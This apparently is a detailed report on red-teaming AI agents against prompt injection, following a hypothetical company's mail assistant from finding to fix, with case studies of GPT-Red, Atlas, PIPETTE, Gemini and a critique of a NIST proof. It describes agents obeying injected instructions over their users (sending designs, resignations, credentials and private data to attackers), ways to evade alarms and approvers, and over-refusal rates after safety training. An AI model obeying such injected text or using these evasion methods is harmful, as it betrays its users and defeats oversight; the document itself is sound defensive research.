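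The engineering company therefore has to keep some full text, at least for a while. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises keeping records of an agent's actions for at least as long as the rollout lasts. The company could keep full text for 30 days, in a store that only two investigators can open, and keep document identifiers and tool records for a year. If a false catalogue sat among the shared documents for months before a request triggered the attack, the year-long record would still link the catalogue to the attack. The company would lose the full text of some attacks that it noticed late, but that seems better than keeping a year of everyone's mail.

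### A year of testing the mail assistant

The calendar below assumes three new model versions and one new tool in the year.

| When | What runs | What stops a release |
|---|---|---|
| Every code change | Software tests, direct calls to the sending tool, a short run of past attacks | The sending tool accepts a forbidden message, or a past attack exceeds its agreed success rate |
| Every night | The same 200 injections; a check of software libraries for known flaws | Ten or more cases of obedience, or a serious library flaw, until someone has investigated |
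| Each of the four major releases | Revised threat model, full scan, three days of red-teaming, repairs and retests, a week in shadow mode | Evidence that more than 1% of attacks make the model try to send a confidential file, or a top-ranked threat that nobody has tested |
| Every quarter | Review of incidents, a sample of logs and newly published attacks | A severe threat with no working safeguard; the company also switches off sending at once |
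| Once a year | Two weeks of red-teaming on a frozen version; full review of the threat model | Any severe finding that the engineers have not repaired |

The annual exercise should also attack the controls around the assistant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a phase in which testers try to stay just below an alarm's threshold or manipulate the person who approves actions. The red team could spread its emails over several days to avoid setting off the alarm, or write an urgent request that a tired employee might approve.

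Only the company's head of security, not the manager who wants the release, can grant an exception. Each exception is in writing, names the threat and a temporary safeguard, and expires after 30 days. OWASP advises testers to set aside attacks whose risk the organisation accepts and keep them for when circumstances change. The company would do the same, and run those attacks again before renewing an exception. It allows no exceptions for a broken rule in the sending tool, because the engineers can repair the code or switch the tool off.

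A company that rents its model cannot always use a gate to delay an update, because the developer may withdraw the old version on a fixed date, whether or not the new one has passed. If the new version fails, the company can switch off the sending tool and still use the model to summarise mail and search files. The engineers should test this reduced setup beforehand, since a malicious email could still put false information into a summary.

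## How does a finding become a fix that holds?

The red team's false-address attack on the mail assistant worked in 9 of 30 trials. A forged supplier catalogue in the shared documents led the assistant to send a dummy design to the testers instead of the contractor. The engineers need a repair that still works when an attacker rewrites the catalogue or the developer replaces the model. They record the work in a *ticket*, which stays open until somebody has repaired the flaw and tested the repair.

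### Reproducing and grouping reports

An engineer begins by repeating the attack. An attack that works 30% of the time still has about a 3% chance of failing ten times in a row, and one that works 2% of the time needs 149 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the engineer stops after five failed tries and closes the report as "cannot reproduce", a real flaw stays in the product.

The engineer should first repeat the attack on the version that the red team tested, and then on the current one, in case a recent change has already removed the flaw. In late 2024, Microsoft's bounty programme for its Copilot assistant required reports to describe a flaw that was new to Microsoft and present in the latest patched version.

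Many reports describe the same flaw. If the red team writes 200 versions of the catalogue and 60 of them work, the company has one finding with 60 examples. A practical test for grouping attacks is whether a single repair would stop them all. Nobody can be sure beforehand, so the engineers should rerun the whole group after the repair and open a new ticket for any attack that still works. Groups can be too broad. A ticket called "the model follows instructions in documents" would cover most prompt injections and might never close.

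The red team's chain needs two tickets because it relied on two weaknesses. The assistant revealed project details in a reply to a stranger, and it later trusted an address from a catalogue. Each ticket should describe the whole chain, or someone could dismiss the leak of a project's name as harmless.

### Rating severity

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains and what the victim has to do. An injection is Critical if, without any user interaction, it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions in that user's name. It is Important if the user has to click something. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is. It does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, and it assesses harmful content separately, without severity ratings.

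On this scale, the false-address attack would probably be rated Important, because an employee has to save the catalogue. But the engineering company has good reason to treat the finding as severe, because saving a supplier's catalogue is ordinary office work and the company could lose an unreleased design.

The success rate also needs care. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn against ranking flaws by success rate alone, since a reliable jailbreak of a chatbot without tools may matter less than an occasional injection against an agent that can read private files. They propose five factors:

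- how exposed the system is
- how feasible the attack is
- its impact
- the maturity of the defences
- how well the organisation could reconstruct an incident

The risk formula lists these factors but doesn't define how to combine them, so it works as a checklist and cannot produce a score.

Feasibility should include the number of attempts an attacker can make, because that number can reverse a ranking. An email attack that works 2% of the time is almost certain to succeed eventually, because a stranger can send hundreds of emails at almost no cost. A forged-catalogue attack that works 30% of the time has about a 66% chance of succeeding if the stranger can get only three catalogues into the shared documents, assuming independent attempts.

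### Finding the cause

A programmer can often trace an ordinary software flaw to a line of code. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces a harmful response, testers have little insight into why it worked or which other prompts would do the same. Engineers therefore usually have to look for a repairable cause in the system around the model.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends looking for a *source*, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a *sink*, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the false-address attack, the shared documents are the source and the sending tool is the sink.

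The engineers can confirm this by changing one thing at a time. They remove the false address from the catalogue, and the drawing goes to the real contractor. They restore the false address and type the correct one in the request, and the drawing again goes to the real contractor. Finally, they call the sending tool without the model and give it the false address, and the tool accepts it. The company can therefore add the missing check to the tool without understanding why the model made the mistake.

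### Where to make the repair

The engineers have six main options. The times below are rough estimates for the mail assistant.

| Repair | Time needed | How well it holds | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off | Minutes | Stops every attack that needs the feature, unless another route leads to the same action | Employees lose the feature |
| Change the standing instructions | Hours | Weak, because the model may not follow them | Can change how the model handles unrelated tasks |
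| Add a filter | Days | Better against known wordings than new ones | Blocks some legitimate messages |
| Ask the employee to confirm | Days | Depends on whether the employee reads the request | Interrupts work, and people start approving by habit |
| Restrict permissions or redesign the tool | Days to weeks | Strong, because code applies the rule whatever the model does | Blocks legitimate tasks that the engineers did not foresee |
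| Adversarial training | Weeks to months, and only the model's developer can do it | Lowers the success rate of many attacks, but rarely to zero | Can make the model refuse ordinary requests |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prefer controls in ordinary code wherever engineers can express the security rule outside the model. These controls are easier to audit and do not depend on the model reasoning correctly under attack. Their general principle is that untrusted text may supply evidence or a draft, but must not authorise an action. The assistant broke this principle when it used the catalogue to determine where a drawing went, even though the catalogue contained no command.

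A filter would probably have missed the catalogue for the same reason. OpenAI says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch fully developed injections, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It cites an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email resembled an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring, and it worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request.

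Confirmation would help if employees saw few requests. Suppose each of the 400 employees sends five messages a day through the assistant and must approve every one. Together they would approve about 42,000 messages in a month of 21 working days. If one of those were an attack, the employee asked to approve it would have little reason to be suspicious. Employees would see far fewer requests if they had to approve a message only when it would send a confidential file to an unfamiliar address. The sending tool should display the actual address and file name, because a manipulated model might misdescribe the message.

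Switching a feature off gives engineers time to build something better. OpenAI offers users a similar choice with Lockdown Mode, which disables live browsing, agent mode and the deep research tool (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). Even this kind of repair needs testing. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers bypassed Lockdown Mode and OpenAI had to patch it.

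### Why blocking a wording is weak

An attacker can disguise a malicious request in many ways, but each version works only if the sending tool delivers a file to the attacker. If a filter stops 95% of reworded attacks, someone who tries 50 wordings has about a 92% chance of getting at least one past it, assuming the attempts are independent. If the sending tool cannot deliver the file to the attacker's address, all 50 fail, as would any new wording.

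A rule in code can also be too narrow. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes two attacks found by researchers at the security company Radware. In the earlier attack, hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's research agent add private data to a web address and open it, which delivered the data to the attacker's site. OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter web addresses. Radware's Zvika Babo then found a way to leak data using only addresses the attacker had prepared. He reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

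OpenAI's rule controlled how ChatGPT formed an address, but ChatGPT could still contact the attacker's site. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a broader rule. OpenAI had considered allowing only well-known sites, but many of these can redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, which can teach people to dismiss warnings without thinking.

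An independent program records public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations. The agent can automatically open an address only if that exact address is already in the record. Otherwise, the agent looks for another site or the user sees a warning. An address that contains somebody's private data is unlikely to be in the record, because it was probably not public before the conversation.

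OpenAI claims only that the check protects against quiet leaks through the address itself, since a page that passes can still contain false or malicious text. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security research blog, suggests also stopping the agent from opening the same address repeatedly in one session, though limited leaks would remain possible. It adds that some developers at OpenAI might not know about the safeguard and might build features without it. A company can guard against this by putting the check in a component that every feature has to use.

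### The Atlas update

OpenAI combined several kinds of repair in its December 2025 update to Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections, and the company worked to improve its defences against the whole class. In one attack that OpenAI published, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritising attacks that the current agent fails to resist. The aim is for the agent to ignore the attacker's instructions and finish what the user asked for. In this case, the training produced a new model version, which OpenAI released to all Atlas users.

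The company also strengthened safeguards around the model. Its staff use records of successful attacks to look for ways to improve monitoring, the model's safety instructions and the wider system. When they see real attackers using a new technique, they can imitate it and put it through the same process.

OpenAI left some of the protection to users. Atlas is designed to ask for confirmation before certain important actions, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI advises users to check these requests carefully, keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, and give it specific tasks instead of telling it to review the inbox and take "whatever action is needed".

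This is a good example of turning an attack into several defences, but it is hard to tell how well they worked because the announcement gives no success rates from before and after the update. It also does not separate the effect of retraining from the effects of the other changes.

OpenAI later published figures for a different class of attack, which an early version of its GPT-Red attack model had discovered. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Several releases separate the two models, so other changes may have contributed to this large improvement. An attacker who can keep trying may still get through, and retraining may help much less against attacks unlike those in the training data. Rules outside the model are therefore still needed, and by March 2026 OpenAI was applying its check on web addresses in Atlas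 too.

### An outdated video component

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a repair to conventional software rather than to a language model's behaviour. Microsoft's red team examined an AI application for processing video that used an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for reading and converting video files. This version had a *server-side request forgery* flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Because the server is inside the organisation's network, it may reach systems that outsiders cannot.

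The testers scanned the services the application used, wrote a malicious video file and uploaded it. They checked the application's responses for details of internal resources. A real attacker might have used the same access to gain further privileges.

The application's owners updated FFmpeg to a secure version, which removed the known flaw. They also moved it into an isolated environment where it could not reach the network's resources. This limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. If another malicious file makes FFmpeg send a request, the request should not reach those resources.

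An engineer can easily check both repairs by reading the version number and trying to open a network connection from inside the isolated environment. A few such checks reveal more about this flaw than hundreds of prompts could, because rewording a prompt cannot restore the old version or reconnect the network.

The mail assistant has a similar component in the library that reads PDF attachments. The library only has to turn a file into text, so the engineers could update it and run it without network access.

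### From a finding to a regression test

A fix can stop working months later, when somebody rewrites the sending tool or the developer releases a new model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, published in January 2026, describes two stages for turning attacks into lasting tests. In the *exploration* stage, people or automated attackers search for inputs that make the system break its rules on safety, privacy or scope. The team then assesses the successful attacks and turns some into reproducible test cases. In the *consolidation* stage, the team adds these to the existing test sets for policy, privacy or factual accuracy.

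The framework also calls for a small, frozen set of regression tests that covers the main tasks and past failures. These run automatically after any change to the model, the prompts or the ranking of search results, and after a major update to the documents. The new answers must still meet the requirements, but their wording can change. Organisations set their own pass marks, and nobody had yet tested the framework across several organisations.

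The regression test for the false-address attack consists of a test folder containing the forged catalogue and a request to send the contractor a drawing. The assistant passes only if the drawing reaches the contractor's real address. An assistant that refuses to send anything fails, which matters because a system that does less is harder to attack.

The engineers should first check the new test on the unrepaired assistant, where the attack should still work in roughly 30% of trials.

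They should keep the original catalogue as a test but not rely on it alone. The red team could give the engineers 140 of its 200 versions and hold back the other 60 until the repair is ready. If the repair stops the 140 but not the 60, it probably depends on details of the examples the engineers saw. Once the engineers have studied the 60 and changed the repair, those versions no longer count as unseen, and the red team has to write more. The red team should also try adaptive attacks on the repair.

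The people who found a flaw are well placed to notice when a fix has failed. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack by the security firm LayerX. Its researchers tricked six AI browsers and browser plugins into acting as if they were playing a game, and all six copied a user's login credentials and sent them to the attacker. LayerX used a harmless file in the demonstration. LayerX says OpenAI fixed the flaw in Atlas, but Anthropic's attempted fix for its Claude extension did not work. Although these are LayerX's own accounts, they show why the ticket for a flaw should stay open until someone has attacked the repaired product.

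Repairs can also cause new problems. A filter may block a customer's urgent complaint, or employees may get used to clicking through a new approval screen without reading it. So the engineers also run several hundred ordinary requests through the repaired system, including difficult ones, such as a request involving a contractor with two offices.

### What a clean retest shows

Suppose an attack has a true success rate of p. The chance that it fails in all of n independent trials is

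(1 − p)^n

To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If no attack succeeds in n trials, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a success | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
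| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Three hundred clean trials therefore rule out only attack success rates above about 1%. At a 1% rate, a stranger who sends 200 independent emails has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the chance is 18%. The result is weaker still if the detector misses successful attacks, because each one is counted as a failed attack.

The number of retests needed depends on the attack's original success rate. If an attack worked only 2% of the time, fifty clean retests are weak evidence of a fix, because a repair that does nothing would often pass. The false-address attack worked 30% of the time, so 30 clean retests are strong evidence that the repair has some effect, though the remaining success rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%.

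The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Repeating a trial 300 times with the same catalogue provides evidence only about that catalogue. If each trial uses a different version, the results provide evidence about the average version, but an attacker will look for the most effective one. GPT-5 Mini's trials with AgentDojo's fixed template were clean, for example, but revised attacks succeeded against it.

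The same calculation applies to mistaken refusals. If 300 normal requests go through without one, up to 1% of normal requests could still be wrongly refused. At 8,000 tasks a day, that could mean as many as 80 mistaken refusals a day, and some of the annoyed employees will look for a way around the safeguard.

A rule in code needs fewer trials, and the engineers can check it by calling the sending tool directly with each kind of forbidden address. They still run the whole assistant several hundred times, in case some route to the outside bypasses the rule.

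### The mail assistant's ticket

The original threat model required the employee to type the address. This rule would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked legitimate requests.

The engineers choose a better design, in which the model can no longer supply an outside address once the assistant has opened a confidential file during a task. Instead, the model gives the sending tool a name, and the tool finds the address in a supplier directory that the purchasing department maintains and the assistant cannot edit. If the name isn't listed, the tool asks the employee to type the address.

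Translating or summarising the design will not get around this rule, because it does not check the message's text. In the false-address attack, the drawing now goes to the real contractor, as the employee intended. The ticket might read as follows, with invented results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A false address in a supplier's catalogue makes the assistant send a drawing to an attacker |
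| Version tested | Model version, standing instructions and settings of both tools, recorded on the day of the attack |
| Attacker | A stranger who knows a project's name and can get an employee to save a document |
| Evidence | 9 successes in 30 red-team trials; 28 in 100 when an engineer repeated the attack |
| Related reports | 200 reworded catalogues, 60 of them kept from the engineers; a separate ticket for the leak of project details |
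| Severity | Severe, because a competitor could obtain an unreleased design and the employees involved would only be doing their normal work |
| Cause | The model can take an address from any document, and the sending tool accepts it |
| Repair on the first day | Switch off sending to outside addresses |
| Lasting repair | After a confidential file is opened, the tool takes outside addresses only from the supplier directory or the employee's own typing |
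| Retest of the rule | 40 direct calls with forbidden addresses, all refused |
| Retest of the assistant | 60 unseen catalogues, five trials each: no drawing reached a false address in 300 trials |
| Ordinary work | 300 genuine requests: 297 reached the right person, and three needed an address that was missing from the directory |
| Regression tests | The direct calls after every code change; the original catalogue and a changing set of new versions after every model update |
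| Remaining risk | Files without a confidential label; an employee who copies the false address from the catalogue; a false entry in the directory; an attacker who controls the contractor's real mailbox |
| Reopen if | A regression test fails, somebody changes how the tool finds addresses, or a drawing reaches the wrong recipient |

The company switches outside sending back on after the retests, and the head of security signs the entry on remaining risk. To reduce that risk, the purchasing department agrees to call a supplier on a number it already has before changing an address in the directory.

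The ticket for the leak of project details stays open. The new rule stops the assistant from replying to a stranger after opening a file labelled confidential, but the project's name also appears in unlabelled meeting notes and schedules. Until the company has checked those files, the engineers disable the search tool whenever the assistant answers a message from an address outside the directory, so employees have to look up the answers to some routine enquiries themselves.

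## Does repeating the cycle make a system safer?

Microsoft measured the effect of a repeated cycle in 2024 while preparing its Phi-3 family of small language models for release. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), engineers collected examples of safe behaviour, trained a model on them and used automatic evaluations to choose a candidate. An independent red team then attacked the candidate, and the team's findings guided the next set of training examples. After several of these "break-fix" rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average than versions without the safety training.

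Microsoft compared models that had no safety training with models that had completed every round. The results are good evidence that the whole process worked, but weaker evidence that the repetition helped, because they don't show how much the later rounds added to the first. The test prompts also came from the red team whose findings had guided the training, so the models may have done worse on unfamiliar attacks. When Microsoft tested a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, role-play over several turns still produced violent and hateful text in all four languages tested.

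Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. On a public test, Phi-3-medium refused 79% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused about 82% of the harmful requests but only 2% of the harmless ones. A drop in harmful answers may therefore be partly due to the model refusing more requests of every kind.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has published the strongest evidence for repeating the cycle. It has used a series of increasingly capable attack models to train each of its main models since GPT-5.3. The latest attack model, GPT-Red, learned through *self-play*, in which an attacker and several defending models train at the same time. In each practice scenario, GPT-Red controls a specific element, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and earns a reward when its text causes a real failure. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and still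 finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red's old attacks stop earning rewards, so it has to find new ones. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to write prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, in a copy of a public contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in the original contest, and that no model was immune. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, which makes the result more convincing. But OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts or how much time each side had, so the comparison doesn't show who would do better with equal effort.

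OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws and was testing new safeguards in July 2026.

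The models trained with these attackers have become more resistant to prompt injection. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release, and only 0.05% of its direct injections worked against Sol. The Decoder points out that about 3.8% of a "stronger" set of injections still succeeded.

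OpenAI checked whether the models had become safer just by doing less. It tested their general abilities and gave them tasks designed to reveal needless refusals. It says normal capabilities were unaffected, but its announcement doesn't include refusal rates. The training should discourage models from doing less, because defenders receive no reward for abandoning the user's task.

A bigger problem is that GPT-Red wrote both the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on and the attacks that produced the 0.05% figure. The test used new scenarios, but the model had already learned the patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. Results from an outside benchmark are less encouraging. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for indirect injections. With up to 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time and against its predecessor,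 GPT-5.5, 20.8% of the time.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and its own models did best in the comparison. The comparison covers only one step in the series, because GPT-5.5 had trained against an earlier attacker. Still, it suggests that the latest round added little protection against other people's indirect attacks, the kind a stranger would send to the mail assistant. Anthropic's models improved on this benchmark, from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the same test.

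### When a larger set of attacks trains a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of red-team attacks trains a better defence. It ran two automated attackers, PISmith and the older RL-Hammer, against two small models on 560 pairs of user tasks and attack goals, and kept every attack that worked. PISmith collected 7,132 successful attacks against Qwen3-4B, and RL-Hammer 4,282.

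The researchers retrained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to copy correct behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. The researchers then tested the models with three attack methods they had not used in training. One used fixed text, and the other two could revise their attacks up to about 250 times per task. The table shows the success rate of whichever method did best, on 40 tasks from AgentDojo.

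| Model and training method | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |

PISmith supplied the larger collection of successful attacks every time, but it produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Most of the differences are small. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so two of the four differences amount to one task each and a third to two tasks. The largest gap is 19 tasks against 11, and even a gap that size would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two results were independent samples. The researchers also chose tasks on which fixed attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates do not estimate how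 often attacks would succeed in general. The experiment supports only the conclusion that a larger collection of successful attacks does not guarantee a better defence.

He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. An attacker rewarded for success can find one trick and reuse it on hundreds of tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have ways to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. For example, thousands of attacks might all pretend that the user's task is already finished. A model trained on them could learn to ignore that claim and still obey an instruction disguised as an item on a to-do list.

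To check this, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, then condensed the descriptions into a "dictionary" of basic strategies. Another model scored how well the dictionary explained attacks from an unfamiliar source, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Both attackers kept adding attacks but few new strategies. As RL-Hammer's collection against Qwen3-4B grew, its dictionary's score levelled off at about 0.2. The score for PISmith's dictionary stagnated or fell after the early part of training.

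PIPETTE, the proposed remedy, gives the attacker a bonus for new strategies:

bonus = s(1 − E)

Here, s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E measures how well the dictionary already explains the attack. The bonus for a successful attack ranges from 0 if it uses only known strategies to 1 if it is completely new. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon stops earning a bonus. This attacker collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than PISmith did, and retraining on them gave worst-case attack success rates of 20% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with supervised training. A large collection can therefore train a good defence if it is varied enough.

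PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. The agent practises checking whether the material it has just read contains an instruction, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. During training, the program compares how likely the agent would be to write each word if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it, and rewards words that are more likely in the first case. This is meant to stop the agent from becoming too cautious to be useful. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks had cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40% to 15%, but with PIPETTE it completed 41%.

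PIPETTE also reduced the success of adaptive attacks. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the stronger of two adaptive methods succeeded on 70% of the 40 tasks before PIPETTE and 5% afterwards. But the attacker was a small model with about 250 attempts per task, and a better-funded attacker might succeed more often. Nobody has checked the strategy scores against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim to have shown that repeated strategies alone caused the gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer.

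PIPETTE also goes through the cycle only once. The attacker never searches the retrained model, which may have weaknesses that the original did not. A second round could be difficult, because an attacker that learns from its successes learns nothing when every attack fails. *RAISED* (2026) reports this problem. Its researchers ran PISmith against their own defence and several others, and in most cases it never earned a reward. They did not count this as evidence of robustness. If the engineering company's automated attacker finds nothing in its third round, the engineers should check it on an older, weaker version of the assistant, as they would check a clean scan.

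### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini shows how misleading it can be to test a model with old attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company generated thousands of successful attacks on its models, paired them with correct responses and used the pairs to train Gemini 2.5. The researchers then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

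The researchers next let three attack programs adapt to Gemini 2.5. In one test, the user asked for a summary of a calendar event, and the attacker used hidden text to try to make the model copy the user's passport number into the event, where the attacker could read it. After the training, the success rate of Beam Search, which adds strings of random-looking text, fell from 98.6% against Gemini 2.0 to zero against Gemini 2.5. The rate for TAP, which writes ordinary sentences, fell only from 100% to 94.6%. In a similar test with email, TAP's rate fell further, from 99.8% to 53.6%, perhaps because the training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

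Ending the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success in the calendar test to 6.2%. The same warning had limited TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning. Its usefulness is limited, however, because people sometimes want an assistant to share private information. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one tool call, and might fail against longer attacks. They tested the model without the guardrails used in Google's products.

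Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness when they attacked 12 published defences. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. For two other methods, one that marks untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request, it rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. Three of the four filters tested let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

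Nasr and colleagues compare this with research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Models became meaningfully more robust only when the attacks kept adapting during training, and only against the kinds of attack used. In GPT-Red's self-play, the attacks do keep adapting, which is a good reason to expect more from it than from earlier training. However, OpenAI used GPT-Red on GPT-5.6 after the self-play had ended, and does not say in its account whether the attacks kept adapting during GPT-5.6's training.

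Defences in ordinary software have done better. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with a cheap adaptive attack. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Some defences that control the system around the model still gave protection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) made more than 20,000 adaptive attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was application code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

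The test favoured this kind of check because the testers had planted the secrets and knew what to look for. The check would probably miss a design that the mail assistant had summarised or translated.

By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models resisted more than 99% of the attacks carried over from the Gray Swan contest, but attackers are also improving. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built from teams of agents that share notes, see one another's best attempts and start from strategies that worked before. It succeeded even against models that had done well on public benchmarks, and every model was less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack.

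The 100 test scenarios had random, harmless goals. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the injection tries to make the agent record someone's vital signs. The results may overstate the risk of serious harm, because a model that would refuse to steal a file might still do this, and because the researchers switched off Gemini's outside protections. Still, an attacker can assemble a harmful act from harmless steps, as the engineering company's red team did. The study also implies that an unchanged system can become less safe because attackers can use better models, so some of the work in each new round only makes up for that loss.

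### A proof that guardrails cannot be complete

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives a mathematical reason why the search for attacks can never end. Vassilev works at NIST, the US standards agency, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in May 2026. The argument builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules that a machine could list leaves some true statements unprovable if the rules can express basic arithmetic. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin gave a version of this theorem about the lengths of computer programs, and Vassilev applies that version to prompts.

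Vassilev assumes that an organisation has a policy that forbids certain prompts, that prompts can be any length, and that computing power is unlimited. The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. Guardrails are represented by a *checker*, C, which receives a statement T and a possible proof p. The checker returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The main theorem states that for any checker there is a true statement T such that

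C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

In other words, the checker can never confirm T, whatever proof it receives. The argument has four steps:

1. Let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, T must be true for some of them.
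2. Suppose the checker could confirm T for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that goes through forbidden prompts and possible proofs in order of length, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
3. This program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and n is one million, the program is about 10,020 bits long.
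4. A program far shorter than n bits has therefore output x, which contradicts T. So the checker cannot confirm T for any forbidden prompt once n is large enough.

NIST presents the result as proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, but the mathematics does not seem to establish this. The statement the checker can't confirm is about program length, but a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Vassilev does not show how the unprovable statement leads to a prompt that gets past the guardrail. The search in the second step also goes through the forbidden prompts, so it requires a program that can already identify them, as a perfect guardrail would have to.

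The broad claim also has a simple counterexample. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite and stops every attack, though it makes the system useless. A correct theorem would therefore have to require the system to remain useful.

Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. This limit makes the set of forbidden prompts finite, so for a large enough n, programs of n bits or fewer can output all of them. T is then false for every forbidden prompt, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker does not confirm a false statement. This result is little help in judging whether anyone can break a real guardrail. The experiments on adaptive attacks support NIST's practical conclusion better than the proof does.

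Even a flawless proof that an attack exists would not show how hard it is to find. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but encryption is still useful because guessing the key would take far too long. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof does not give attackers a method for finding attacks. NIST advises having red teams search constantly for new attacks, updating guardrails as they find them, and limiting the damage and recovering quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's stated goal is to make finding new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

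### How a small chance adds up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the 0.05% success rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's direct injections, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in 100 attempts, 39% in 1,000 and 99% in 10,000. If a stranger's emails worked at the same rate, sending three to each of the engineering company's 400 employees would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

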